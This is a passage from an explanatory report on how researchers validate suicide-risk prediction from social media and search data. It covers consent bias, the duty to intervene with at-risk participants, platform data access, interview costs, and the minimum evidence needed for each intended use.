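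At the general population's suicide rate, 8,200 consenting participants out of 10,000 would have about 12 deaths by suicide in ten years, compared with two or three among 1,700. Both numbers are too small to test a forecast of deaths, so researchers would have to pool many such studies.

Refusals to share data also change the makeup of the sample. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, respondents who had sought help from health services after self-harm were more willing to share health data than those who had self-harmed without seeking help. A sample linked to health records could therefore overstate how often self-harm is recorded in them. Respondents were also less willing to share social media data than health data. *Exploring Suicidal Ideation Using an Innovative Mobile App-Strength Within Me* had to leave Facebook posts out of its model because too few participants agreed to share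 them.

People in medical care may be more willing to share their data. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* cites a study in which 71% of emergency patients who used Facebook or Twitter agreed to let researchers compare their posts with their medical records.

One argument for linking everyone's records without consent is that the people missing from a consented sample may be those who matter most. British law allows this for some research, and most of the men in the Bristol data were included this way. It is much harder to justify for private posts and searches, which people did not create as part of their care. Researchers who rely on consent can compare the questionnaire answers of those who agree and those who refuse. Asking early also helps. Jaswal and colleagues found that people were more likely to allow matching by name if interviewers had not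 asked for a saliva sample first.

### The duty to act

A researcher who learns that a participant intends to attempt suicide tonight has to do more than record the answer as a label. But people may stop answering honestly if they expect a "yes" to lead to a police visit, and effective help will change the outcome the researcher is trying to predict.

Comtois and colleagues matched their response to the level of risk. Every survey listed sources of help, and the system automatically sent the list to anyone who reported high distress or a strong wish to die. Interviewers worked out a plan with each person for coping and finding support. When one participant threatened suicide if they were turned away from the study, a clinical psychologist on the team spoke to them and confirmed that they were in treatment.

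This seems the right balance. Researchers should tell participants, before they answer, what will trigger a call, and should record every intervention so that they can analyse those cases separately. Researchers running the two-stage study in the example would have to prepare for about 410 conversations with people at risk, so they would need a clinician on call throughout.

### Platform rules on data access

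Technology companies have good reason to restrict access to people's posts and searches, because someone could use an app that copies them for blackmail instead of research. But these restrictions also prevent outsiders from checking the companies' own suicide-detection systems. Comtois and colleagues write that companies have so far declined such scrutiny.

Relying on participants to donate their data without help works poorly. Google lets users download their own data, but the team lost 506 of 660 people when it asked them to donate their searches unaided. Staff then began guiding participants through the process by video. Google also changed its data format and policies several times during the study, and each privacy review of the team's app took two to three weeks.

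Secure data enclaves let researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. The CLPsych 2021 teams worked in one that had no internet access and allowed nothing in or out without review. This caused delays, and five of the 21 teams that signed up submitted results by the deadline. Slow approvals would matter less in a longer project. An enclave run with a technology company could let outsiders test the company's models on real conversations or searches, which seems better than asking each user to donate a file.

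### The cost of interviews

*Feasibility and acceptability of a two-phase survey* justifies its design by noting that interviewing everyone in a large group is uneconomical. Comtois and colleagues eventually paid participants $50 per interview. If each interview also took an hour and a half of staff time at $40 an hour (an invented but plausible figure), it would cost $110. The 1,775 interviews in the example would then cost about $195,000, compared with $1.1 million for interviewing all 10,000 people. Fraud checks, training and clinical cover would add to both totals.

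A small team could start with 200 randomly chosen positives for about $22,000. It would learn that roughly 40% to 52% of the positive labels were correct, precise enough to show that about half were wrong, but it would learn nothing about missed cases. Still, false positives cause most of the loss in measured accuracy when the outcome is rare, so the money would be better spent this way than on recruiting thousands more people to answer the same questionnaire.

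### Evidence needed for each use

Not every model needs all of this. The table gives the minimum evidence that would support each use, assuming the researchers test the model on new people similar to those it will serve.

| Intended use | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Research on distress in groups | Questionnaire answers from respondents who pass several kinds of quality check, with interviews of a random sample of positives. Conclusions should be about reported thoughts, not attempts. |
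| Screening for current suicidal thoughts | Two-stage interviews that include negatives, and the false alarm rate at the true prevalence. |
| Triage of messages | Trained clinicians' ratings of a random sample of messages, including ones the system did not flag. |
| Forecasting attempts | Follow-up over a stated period, with attempts established by detailed questions or interviews and by medical records where they exist. Predicted risks should match observed rates. |
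| Forecasting deaths | Linkage to a death register in a group large enough to include at least 100 or so deaths by suicide, with results for men and women separately. |
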